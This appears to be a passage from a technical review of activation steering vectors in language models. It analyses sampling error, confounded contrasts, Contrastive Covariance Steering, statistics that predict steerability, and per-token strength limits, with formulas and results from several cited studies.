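The bound depends on the total variance, tr Σ, but not on how it is distributed across directions. An isotropic cloud with the same tr Σ would give an error with the same expected squared length, but in 4,096 dimensions only about ‖δ‖²/2,000 of it would lie along any one direction. When the variance is unequal, the error is concentrated in the high-variance directions. If the highest-variance direction corresponds to something like topic, adding the vector pushes the text towards whichever topic happened to be more common in one set.

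Measured in standard deviations, the typical error is √(2/n) along every axis, or 0.32 at n = 20, so it is no larger along the long direction than along the others. Multiplying the steering vector by α also multiplies this error, which reaches 1.6 standard deviations at α = 5.

A difference between two classes can be easy to detect even when its direction is poorly estimated. Aimoldin and colleagues give an example with isotropic noise in 256 dimensions, where a statistical test detects the shift 99.9% of the time but the expected squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is only about a third. In general, the signal-to-noise ratio needed to detect a shift in d dimensions grows with √d, while the ratio needed to find its direction grows with d.

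*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured how quickly real steering vectors stabilise as prompt pairs are added, using 36 behaviour datasets and layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. For each dataset, it compared vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity to the reference exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

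These figures are slightly too high because the reference includes the subsets and shares their errors. If a vector from 100 pairs has a cosine of 0.9 with the reference, a rough calculation puts its cosine with the true δ at 0.87. The same calculation gives 0.63 for a vector from 20 pairs. Sampling error is therefore a minor problem for vectors built from hundreds of multiple-choice pairs, but a serious one for those built from a handful of prompts.

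The n in these formulas counts independent examples, which may be far fewer than the number of activations. Aimoldin and colleagues show why this matters using recordings from people who wore both a clinical brain-activity monitor and a headband while they slept. They estimated the difference between the devices from some sleepers and removed it from the recordings of others. When the estimate came from one sleeper, 69% of the difference remained, even with 128 half-minute recordings. About half remained with four sleepers, and an eighth with 32. Similarly, tokens from one response share a topic and a style, so averaging over more of them does not remove what is peculiar to that response.

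### What matched pairs cancel

Matched pairs can reduce sampling error a great deal. Suppose the two prompts in a pair have the same content, and this content contributes the same vector to both activations. The covariance within a class is then Σ = Σ_content + Σ_rest. Subtraction removes the shared vector, so after n pairs the error has covariance

2Σ_rest / n

instead of 2Σ/n. If content accounts for 90% of the variance along the long direction, 20 pairs estimate δ in that direction as accurately as 200 unmatched examples per class. Pairing helps most in high-variance directions if the variance there comes mainly from content.

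*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs of this kind. A language model supplied 100 subjects for each concept, and each subject appears in two sentences that differ only in the last word or phrase, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Each subject appears equally often in both sets, so it contributes the same amount to both means, apart from any interaction with the emotion. Which sentences are paired together does not affect δ, so the benefit comes from having the same content in both sets.

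*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives an idea of how much variance pairing can remove, although it measured a single score on test items and did not build a steering vector from the pairs. The difference between two conditions had an effect size (the mean difference divided by a standard deviation) of 0.502 when the paper compared each item with itself, and 0.0803 when it treated the conditions as separate samples. If the paired figure uses the standard deviation of the differences, as is usual, pairing reduced the variance of a difference by a factor of about 78.

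Natural pairs don't always exist. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) instead pair each token's activation in the positive set with the most similar activation in the negative set, measured by cosine similarity, and subtract the negative activation from the positive one. An activation reflects both the token and its context, so the subtraction should cancel the token's contribution and leave the difference in context.

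Several positive activations can be paired with the same negative activation, which then counts more than once, so the average of these differences is generally not δ. The closest negative activation may also be close partly because it resembles the positive one in the trait itself, and subtracting it then removes some of the trait too.

### Confounded contrasts

A larger sample doesn't help if the two sets differ systematically in something besides the trait. Suppose a topic shifts activations by a vector t, and that it occurs in a share p₊ of the positive examples and p₋ of the negative ones. If the topic and the trait simply add, the difference in means approaches

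trait shift + (p₊ − p₋)t

as n grows. The extra term disappears only if the topic is equally common in both sets.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of language models that write by gradually filling in a whole passage, describes such a failure. Its experiments took features for formal style from a corpus in which the formal texts were news articles and government proceedings. Steered towards formality, one model repeated "president of the Senate" instead of writing a formal review. The method selected features by contrast rather than by a difference in means, but the fault lay in the contrast between the texts.

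Labels can cause the same problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors intended to improve reasoning about whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. The vectors contrast a model's successes with its failures. On the contradiction items, nearly every success was an answer of "contradiction" and nearly every failure an answer of "entailment", so the vector was bound to capture a preference for one label, whether or not it captured any reasoning. A vector from the first principal component had the same fault. The paper's suggested remedies include balancing the labels within the successes and failures, and swapping the labels in the prompts.

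*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compares steering vectors built from matched and unmatched prompts. The vectors were meant to make Qwen3-4B, a small open model, decline to answer for three reasons: the question was ambiguous, it concerned something the model could not know, or it was harmful. The matched vectors came from 64 pairs of prompts that shared a template, such as one asking who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and another asking who wrote an invented novel. The unmatched vectors came from two sets of prompts drawn from separate sources. With all the vectors scaled to the same length, the matched ones changed the rate of abstention more for all three reasons, whether they were added or subtracted.

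Scaling the vectors to the same length helps explain the result. If a confound is perpendicular to the trait shift and equally long, the vector's component along the trait is only 71% of its length. But the test questions used the same kind of template as the matched training data, which gave the matched vectors an advantage. The matched vectors should also have had less sampling error, and the experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of removing confounds. A shared template also does not remove every confound. One pair matched a harmful request for a lock-picking tutorial with a request for a tutorial on drafting a meal plan, so the two requests differed in topic as well as harmfulness.

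Confounds are a fault of the data, and they would bias δ even in a perfectly isotropic cloud. Anisotropy can make them worse, because it allows a confound to shift the mean further. A topic that occurs in a share p of a class contributes p(1 − p)‖t‖² to the variance along t. This cannot exceed the total variance in that direction, so

‖t‖ ≤ standard deviation along t / √(p(1 − p))

A topic that appears in half of the texts can shift activations by at most two standard deviations. That is a length of 2 if the variance is 1 in every direction, but 20 if the variance along t is 100. In the second case, even a small imbalance in the topic between the sets could outweigh the trait.

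### Contrastive Covariance Steering

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, try to remove confounds without knowing in advance what they are. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), uses examples of many concepts. It looks for directions in which examples of the target concept lie far from the overall average while examples of the other concepts stay close to it. For a target concept t, the steps are:

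1. Average the activations for each concept c to get its mean μ_c, and average these means to get the grand mean μ_G. The target's displacement is δ_t = μ_t − μ_G.
2. Compute each concept's scatter around the grand mean, S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ. This combines the variance within the concept and the displacement of its mean.
3. Subtract the average scatter S̄ of the other concepts, multiplied by a weight r ≥ 0, from the scatter of the target: A_t = S_t − rS̄.
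4. Take the k eigenvectors of A_t with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix W, and project the displacement onto them: v = WWᵀδ_t.

The last step maximises tr(WᵀA_tW) over all sets of k perpendicular unit vectors. This trace is the target's mean squared distance from the grand mean within the chosen directions, minus r times the average for the other concepts. The top k eigenvectors of A_t give the exact maximum, so the method needs no training. Xenos and colleagues then add v, scaled to a chosen fraction of each activation's length.

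They tested the method by planting a topic confound in data for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark that scores text from 0 to 2 for expressing a concept while staying fluent and following the instruction. They sorted the instructions into five topics, then built one dataset with the natural mix of topics and another of equal size with about 90% of its examples from one topic. For reference, they included an oracle that used the topic labels to remove the planted direction.

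| Vector | Score with planted topic | Cosine with topic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement from grand mean, no projection | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| CCS | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Oracle | 0.583 | 0 |

The unprojected vector scored 0.565 on the natural mix, so planting the topic lowered its score by 46%. CCS kept 88% of its natural-mix score. A vector with a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction has only 53% of its length orthogonal to that direction, which is consistent with the size of the drop.

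The projection can distinguish a confound from the target trait only by using examples of the other concepts. Suppose the planted topic appears in 90% of the target's examples but only 20% of the examples of each of many other concepts. In units of ‖t‖², the topic then contributes about 0.58 to the target's scatter and 0.16 to the average scatter of the others. By this measure the topic resembles a property of the target, and the penalty outweighs it only if r exceeds a threshold, which is about 3.6 if nothing else varies in that direction and lower otherwise. If a confound never appears in the other concepts, the method cannot distinguish it from the trait.

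CCS beat all six other steering methods on four ordinary benchmarks with each of three models. The results for Gemma-2-9B include the strongest competitor on each benchmark. The TruthfulQA score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The last two benchmarks measure how strongly the text expresses a personality trait or an emotion, out of 100.

| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
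|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Difference in means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Principal components | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Linear-AcT | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
| CCS | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |

Linear-AcT adjusts each coordinate separately so that its distribution matches the target's. On AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any steering method for all three models.

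Part of CCS's lead comes from tuning. Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept, while the only adjustable setting for the difference in means was its strength. With k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept, CCS still beat every other steering method in 10 of the 12 combinations. Its AxBench score on Gemma fell from 0.84 to 0.70, and its personality score fell to 76.5, just below the score for the difference in means.

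Centring and projection both contributed. On AxBench, projecting an ordinary difference in means raised its score by 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model, and projecting the displacement from the grand mean raised its score by 0.17 to 0.19. The method needed few comparison concepts. In a test with 20 target concepts, the score was 0.811 with 10 comparison concepts and 0.814 with 20, then fell with 50.

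The benchmark scores came mostly from a language model acting as judge, so Xenos and colleagues also asked 23 people to rate 296 responses without knowing which method had produced them. The people ranked the five methods in the same order as the judge. Both gave CCS a score of 1.01 and no other method more than 0.66. This agreement supports the ranking more than the individual ratings, because most responses had only one human rater, and the correlation between human and judge ratings of single responses was 0.55 for the presence of the concept and 0.19 for fluency.

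CCS kept its advantage over a difference in means through 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. The share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with CCS, and from 36% to 10% with a difference in means.

### The missing comparison with Fisher's discriminant

The baselines did not include a whitened vector or Σ⁻¹δ, the direction from Fisher's discriminant analysis. Xenos and colleagues mention Fisher's method only as related work, noting that it finds one set of directions for all classes while CCS finds a separate set for each target.

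The two are closer than this distinction suggests. With k = 1, the steering vector lies along the top eigenvector of A_t. Writing λ for its eigenvalue and rearranging the eigenvector equation gives

v ∝ (λI + rS̄ − Σ_t)⁻¹δ_t

If every concept has the same covariance Σ and the other means lie close to the grand mean, this becomes

v ∝ (λI + (r − 1)Σ)⁻¹δ_t

For r > 1, this is Fisher's direction with a multiple of the identity added to the covariance. The vector that best reduces Mahalanobis distance under a cap on raw length has the same form. If Σ = diag(1, 10) and δ_t = (3, 2), with the trait on the first axis and a confound on the second, the displacement is 34 degrees from the trait axis. The projection leaves this angle unchanged when r = 1 and reduces it to 14 degrees when r = 3.

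This case occurs in practice, although real concepts will not share exactly the same covariance. Tuning selected k = 1 for 17 of the 50 AxBench concepts on Llama-3.1-8B. CCS's success therefore seems to conflict with the earlier experiments in which Σ⁻¹δ steered worse than δ. The added λI may explain the difference, because it limits how much the inverse magnifies poorly estimated low-variance directions. A fair test would tune a λI term for both CCS and Σ⁻¹δ before comparing them.

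The projection may also work for reasons other than removing confounds. For 5 of the 21 combinations of emotion and model, tuning selected r = 0, which removes the penalty on the other concepts. The projection then keeps only the directions in which the target's own activations lie furthest from the grand mean. This could help by removing sampling error from thousands of low-variance directions, but it would keep a confound that lies along a high-variance direction.

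## Whether spread predicts which steering vectors fail

If variance in non-target directions spoils steering vectors, behaviours with more scattered activations should be harder to steer. In tests across dozens of behaviours, steering tends to fail where the gap between the classes is small compared with their spread. But the gap seems to matter more than the spread, and most of the tests measure total variance, which reveals little about how unevenly it is distributed across directions.

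### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested contrastive activation addition (CAA) on 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them about a model's personality, opinions and attitude to its own goals. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question they computed

m = logit(answer with the trait) − logit(answer without it)

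where a logit is the score the model gives a token before the softmax. They measured m at seven strengths from α = −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the steerability. If the slope is negative for an input, the input is anti-steerable, because adding the vector makes the answer with the trait less likely.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Datasets with low median steerability often had two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. The choice of layer does not explain the failures. When Tan and colleagues repeated their search over layers on the worst datasets, the best layer was nearly always the one they had already used. Datasets that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

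The form of the answer explains some of the variation in steerability. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that the trait answer was "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No". Even so, many vectors worked much better when the trait answer had one particular letter or word, which varied by dataset. This bias accounted for a large part of the variance in some datasets, but in others most of the variance remained unexplained.

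A bias of this kind could produce an anti-steering rate of one half by itself. Suppose a vector changes logit(A) − logit(B) by the same amount c on every question. Then m rises by c when "A" is the trait answer and falls by c when "B" is, so half of a balanced dataset moves the wrong way. To favour the trait answer whichever letter it has, the later layers must combine the added vector with the order of the options in the prompt. If this adds a change t towards the trait answer, the total change is t + c on half of the questions and t − c on the other half. When t is smaller than the size of c, half of the inputs are still anti-steerable, and the steerabilities form two clusters. This requires a weak trait effect but no unusual spread in the activations.

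Some papers use "anti-steerable" more loosely. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) applies it to about a quarter of its prompts, on which standard strengths produced no meaningful change in m. Raising the strength to 8 almost always changed m, but often made the text incoherent or took it off topic. The one-quarter figure counts inputs for which m barely changes, so it isn't comparable with a count of inputs for which m changes in the wrong direction.

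### Directional agreement and separation along δ

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of the training activations that predict these failures. They used 36 of the same datasets and layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. With α = 1, steering shifted the model's output the wrong way on about a third of all test inputs, and the rate for individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

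One of their predictors is directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences and their mean:

directional agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(Δᵢ, δ), where Δᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻

It is 1 if every pair differs in the same direction. The other predictor is the discriminability index d′, which measures how far apart the classes are after projection onto δ, in standard deviations. When both classes have the same covariance Σ,

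d′ = ‖δ‖ / σ_δ

where σ_δ is the standard deviation of a class along δ. A high d′ means that the two classes overlap little in that direction.

Directional agreement and d′ both had significant rank correlations with steering success across the 36 datasets. Where either was higher, the vector had a larger average effect on m and fewer inputs were anti-steerable. The two classes were fully separate along δ in the most steerable datasets and overlapped in the least steerable ones.

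Braun's longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, helps to show what directional agreement measures. The lengths of the differences Δᵢ vary little within a dataset. In the most steerable datasets their average is about twice the length of δ, and in the least steerable it is more than four times, because differences that point in conflicting directions cancel when averaged. If all the Δᵢ had exactly the same length, directional agreement would equal the length of δ divided by that length. It would then be about 0.5 in the best datasets and below 0.25 in the worst. The mean squared length of the differences is ‖δ‖² + tr Σ_Δ, where Σ_Δ is the covariance of the differences, so

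directional agreement ≈ 1 / √(1 + tr Σ_Δ / ‖δ‖²)

Directional agreement therefore depends mainly on the total variance of the differences relative to the squared length of δ, and changes little whether that variance lies in one direction or a thousand.

### Signal-to-noise ratio in newer models

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and to 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They built the vectors from half of each dataset, measured steerability on the other half, and did this at many layers. Their main predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio,

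SNR = ‖μ‖² / (tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻)

where μ is their symbol for the difference in means δ, and Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariances of the two classes. They compared it with three other measures:

- Mean alignment is the same quantity as directional agreement.
- Manifold capacity is 2/N, where N is the smallest number of dimensions in which random projections of the two clouds can still be separated by a flat boundary with high probability. It depends on the shape of the clouds as well as on the gap between them, so a high value does not identify which of the two is responsible.
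- Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences Δᵢ occupy, using the distances between nearest neighbours.

The table gives their correlations with steerability. The last two columns give correlations pooled across models, after removing differences between datasets in one and between layers in the other.

| Measure | Pearson correlation, six models | Rank correlation, six models | Pearson, datasets controlled | Pearson, layers controlled |
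|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai conclude that SNR is the best predictor. It had the highest Pearson correlation in five of the six models, but mean alignment had a slightly higher rank correlation in all six. The two measures are closely related, so their results should be similar. If the two members of each pair varied independently within their classes, tr Σ_Δ would equal tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻, and mean alignment would be roughly √(SNR / (1 + SNR)).

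### Total variance and anisotropy

SNR uses only the traces of the covariances, so it cannot detect anisotropy. Three two-dimensional examples illustrate this, each with δ = (2, 0) and equal covariances for the two classes.

| Cloud | Σ | SNR | d′ | Condition number κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched along δ | diag(9, 1) | 0.2 | 0.67 | 9 |
| Stretched across δ | diag(1, 9) | 0.2 | 2.00 | 9 |
| Round | diag(5, 5) | 0.2 | 0.89 | 1 |

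Although the two clouds have the same SNR, a classifier that projects activations onto δ, with a threshold halfway between the means, would misclassify about 37% of activations in the first and 16% in the second.

The index d′ does depend on where the variance lies, but it doesn't measure anisotropy either. A round cloud with a variance of 9 in every direction would have the same d′ as the cloud stretched along δ. A low d′ can therefore mean that the class is wide everywhere, that it is wide only along δ, or that the gap is small. Using d′ and SNR together removes some of this ambiguity. In d dimensions, with the same covariance in both classes,

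variance along δ / average variance = 2d × SNR / d′²

For the three clouds this gives 1.8, 0.2 and 1.

Another approach is to compare d′ along δ with d′ along the Fisher direction Σ⁻¹δ, where it reaches its maximum of √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). Their difference is the separation lost by projecting onto δ. In *Understanding Unreliability*, Braun made the measurements needed for this comparison by repeating the analysis with the Fisher direction and with the weights of a logistic classifier. Across datasets, d′ along δ was significantly correlated with d′ along the logistic direction but not with d′ along the Fisher direction. The study concludes that separation predicts steering whichever projection one uses, which is too strong given the Fisher result.

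Neither conclusion about the Fisher direction is secure, because Braun fitted it to 500 activations per class in 4,096 dimensions and then measured the separation on the same activations. With so few points in so many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups, even randomly labeled ones. The logistic classifier has the same problem. Its closer agreement with δ may come from its training, since Im and Li showed that the first training step can be exactly parallel to δ. Measuring d′ on fresh activations would make the comparison informative.

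### The gap matters more than the spread

Any of these ratios can be low because the spread is large or because δ is short. Bhattarai and Alhanai separated the two on their 26 personality datasets by correlating the numerator and denominator of SNR separately with steerability. In all six models, the numerator ‖μ‖² had the stronger rank correlation, between 0.44 and 0.74, compared with −0.30 to −0.59 for the denominator, total variance. The Pearson correlations for total variance were weak, between −0.12 and −0.25. Larger spread was associated with worse steering, but depth may explain part of that relation, because the test pooled all layers and activations usually grow from layer to layer.

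Braun and colleagues' plots rescale each dataset so that its class means lie at −1 and 1, which makes a cloud with a short δ look wide even if its variance is ordinary. The least steerable datasets appear much wider along δ in these plots, so the plots may overstate the role of spread.

Part of the relation between ‖δ‖ and steerability follows from the definition of steerability, which is the change in m per unit of α when the vector αδ is added. If one behaviour's δ is twice as long as another's and the model responds equally to each unit of length, the first behaviour will have twice the steerability. The fraction of anti-steerable inputs is less affected by this, because doubling a small step changes the size of its effect but not its sign. Braun's correlations with that fraction are therefore better evidence that something beyond vector length is involved.

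Changing the prompts tests this more directly. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven types of prompt, some with an instruction or five worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. When prompts with these additions left out the final answer, the differences agreed so closely that, in most datasets, a vector built from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full data. Yet these vectors did not steer much more reliably, as they should have if disagreement between the differences caused the failures. For every prompt type, between 29% and 43% of inputs moved the wrong way, and no type was consistently best.

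This test has limitations. Every positive prompt with an instruction contains the same instruction, so high agreement may partly reflect its wording. The vectors also came from a different token position, and the test questions used the format of the original CAA prompts. Still, the result suggests that reducing spread is not enough to make a vector reliable. Evidence from one of the least steerable datasets, ranked 32nd of 36, also suggests this. With the original prompts, vectors computed from subsets of its data were as stable as those of the top-ranked dataset. Both sets had an average cosine of 0.90 to their full-data vector.

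### Rival explanations

Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that SNR predicts steering because it indicates how well δ recovers the true direction of the trait. They tested this with artificial activations, each a sum of one target direction and many irrelevant ones. Across 6,000 runs, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. Ordinary sampling error explains this result, but it has less effect in the real datasets. Even with a directional agreement of 0.25, a vector from 250 pairs should have a cosine of about 0.97 with the mean difference that unlimited data would give. The artificial data also contained no confounds.

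Braun prefers the explanation that some traits have no single direction. Suppose half of the pairs differ by a vector a and the other half by a perpendicular vector b of equal length. Then δ lies halfway between them and has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Random noise around a single direction could give the same directional agreement, so the measure cannot distinguish the two cases. The two clusters that Tan and colleagues saw are consistent with either a trait made of two behaviours or a preference for one answer letter.

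There is also evidence that a behaviour's own δ is not always the best direction for it. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering* reports that, for four of five datasets, the vector that most often moved answers in the intended direction was built for another behaviour. In two of those four, its cosine with the dataset's own vector was negative. Picking the best of several vectors after the fact exaggerates this effect, but the effect is hard to explain if each δ captures its trait well and spread is the only obstacle.

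Poor prompts are another possible cause. The template is an unlikely cause, because the same datasets tended to be hard to steer with all seven prompt types, even though the vectors had cosines as low as 0.07 with one another. But all seven types used the same questions and labels, so ambiguous questions would affect every version. The agreement between models that Tan and colleagues found is similarly ambiguous. Different models may represent these traits in similar ways, or some datasets may be bad for any model. Anti-steering is not simply a fixed property of certain questions, however, because which inputs moved the wrong way depended on the prompt type, and for some pairs of types the correlation across inputs was negative.

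Separation may also fail to predict steering because later layers do not use the direction that separates the classes. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied prompts with a one-word answer, such as the continent a country belongs to. On Gemma 2 2B, a logistic probe classified the activations with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but adding δ at early layers had no effect. Billa instead predicts steering from the share of prompts for which the logit lens gives the right answer at an intermediate layer. In each of five models, the peak share had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect over 24 pairs of concepts.

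Some of that correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Without them, it fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or above in the larger ones. The measure also requires a single correct token, which a trait like sycophancy doesn't have. But Billa's early layers clearly show that good separation isn't sufficient for steering, since classes there are easy to separate and steering does nothing.

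The correlations may rest on fewer independent cases than they appear. All three studies of behaviour datasets draw heavily on the same collection of questions, and Braun's results come from one model. Bhattarai and Alhanai treat every combination of dataset and layer as an observation, although neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow. They also controlled for datasets and layers separately instead of together. A few unusual datasets are unlikely to explain the whole correlation, because SNR predicted steerability within the personality, truthfulness and safety groups, though the truthfulness and safety groups contain only five and seven datasets.

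### An experiment that would isolate anisotropy

An easy first step would be to use d′ and SNR to compute the ratio of the variance along δ to the average variance for each existing dataset. Researchers could then check whether this ratio predicts anti-steering among datasets with similar ‖δ‖ and total variance.

A proper experiment would change only the directions in which the variance lies. One could build δ from several hundred pairs and use the same vector and strength throughout. One would select sets of test questions from a large pool so that their activations have the same mean and trace but different variances along δ. The sets should also match in their unsteered values of m and in how often each letter is the trait answer. If more inputs moved the wrong way in the set with more variance along δ, the direction of the variance would matter independently of its total.

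The shape of the cloud could have the opposite effect on building the vector. Sampling error along δ changes only the vector's length, while error across δ changes its direction. With few training pairs, the cloud stretched along δ should therefore give the more accurate direction, even though it has the lower d′. To test this, one could build vectors from small training sets with equal traces but different shapes, scale them to the same length, and compare them on the same questions.

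## How far a steering vector pushes activations from their normal range

A steering vector that points in the right direction can still do harm if it is too long, and the length it can safely have depends on how much activations vary along that direction. Along an axis where activations have a standard deviation of 10, a push of 5 units moves them half a standard deviation and leaves most of them within their usual range. Along an axis where the standard deviation is 1, the same push moves them five standard deviations, and in a normal distribution fewer than one point in a million lies that far from the mean. A strength α that suits the first axis is therefore ten times too large for the second.

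The problem also arises within a single vector. If v = (5, 5) on the two axes above, scaling it to move activations one standard deviation along the long axis also moves them ten standard deviations along the short one.

A long push is sometimes necessary. If the two classes lie five standard deviations apart on the short axis, the vector has to cover that distance. The relevant measure is how far the steered activation ends up from the target class.

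### What too strong a push does to the text

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics, to measure the damage from steering. They compared 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, with up to 500 concepts. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. Other metrics covered knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests.

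The table shows how much each method changed the three ratings on English prompts, compared with the unsteered model. Each method ran at the strength that gave the best combined rating, so the figures reflect a trade-off among the three ratings.

| Method | 2B: concept gained | 2B: relevance lost | 2B: fluency lost | 9B: concept gained | 9B: relevance lost | 9B: fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
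| Instruction in the prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Spherical steering | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Random split of the examples | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A-PSR learns its direction by training and adjusts the strength for each token. On the smaller model, steering with the difference in means reduced relevance and fluency by nearly as much as it increased expression of the concept. Side effects generally grew with strength, and any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt also did more damage on average over eleven side-effect metrics. This result held for both models in more than 99.8% of draws when the metrics' weights were drawn uniformly at random.

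A steering strength that suits one set of inputs can be wrong for another. Yang and colleagues built their vectors from English text and steered answers to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish without changing α. With difference-in-means vectors on the smaller model, the gain in the concept stayed at 0.31, but the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 and the loss of relevance from 0.27 to 0.61. One would expect this if activations in other languages start nearer the edge of their range, but the study did not measure where they start.

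The random control is the difference between the means of two random halves of the examples, so it is pure sampling error and follows the covariance of the activations. That makes it a fairer control than a vector drawn uniformly from all directions. Adding it did almost no harm, but the experiment did not match distances in standard deviations, so the control may also have moved activations less far by that measure than the real vectors did.

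Distance cannot fully explain side effects. An ellipsoid is symmetric, so adding αv and subtracting it move activations equally far from the centre on average. Yet Yang and colleagues found that weak steering with some vectors raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and that reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. They suggest that the concept and the tested ability overlap inside the model. Such overlaps are hard to detect by comparing vectors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, and found that similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the coupling.

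Steering can also do harm by pushing tokens unnecessarily. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method that corrected only tokens on the wrong side of a decision boundary. When the method steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty, neutral tokens also fell on the wrong side, so it pushed them too, and the MMLU score dropped by 16. Steering towards compassion with the same method left the model's abilities largely intact.

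### In-Distribution Steering

If the safe strength varies from one activation to the next, one can compute it for each. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, push every token as far as possible towards the target behaviour without leaving the range of activations that already show it. The steps are:

1. Sort prompts by whether the model shows the behaviour on them, record the activation at the last token of each, and take the difference in means as v. Do this at every layer.
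2. Pool the two groups and run principal component analysis (PCA), keeping enough components to hold 40% of the variance.
3. In this smaller space, compute the mean μ₊ and covariance Σ₊ of the group that shows the behaviour, and the Mahalanobis distance of each member from μ₊. Let ε be the distance that 95% of them fall within.
4. For each token, find the largest α that keeps the steered activation within ε.
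5. Steer only at layers where v separates the two groups well enough, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) above 0.7.

Step 4 needs no search. Write x for the token's activation and u for the steering vector, both in the smaller space. The squared distance after steering is a quadratic in α, so the limit is the larger root of aα² + bα + c = 0, where

a = uᵀΣ₊⁻¹u

b = 2uᵀΣ₊⁻¹(x − μ₊)

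c = (x − μ₊)ᵀΣ₊⁻¹(x − μ₊) − ε²

If the quadratic has no real root, the line through x along u misses the ellipsoid, and the method uses α = −b/2a, which moves the activation to the point on that line closest to the ellipsoid.

Suppose Σ₊ = diag(100, 1) and u = (10, 1). For a normal cloud in two dimensions, ε is about 2.45. A token that starts at the mean of the other class, with offset x − μ₊ = (−10, −1), gets α = 2.73. A token with offset (−10, 1) gets only 1.41, because it already sits to one side on the short axis and the push moves it further that way. Both end on the boundary of the ellipsoid, well past the centre, because the rule selects the strongest admissible push rather than the one that gives the most typical result. The formula can also give a negative α. A token with offset (0, 5) gets α = −2.5, which moves it away from the behaviour.

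Vogels and colleagues compared the method with contrastive activation addition (CAA) at fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5, and with MERA, which pushes each activation until its projection on v reaches a threshold. They used six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their control score is the share of wrong answers that steering corrects, or, when steering makes things worse, minus the share of right answers that it spoils. For perplexity, lower is better. The averages over the six models are:

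| Method | Control, one-token answers | Control, open-ended text | Perplexity, open-ended text |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.38 | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| CAA, α = 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| CAA, α = 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |

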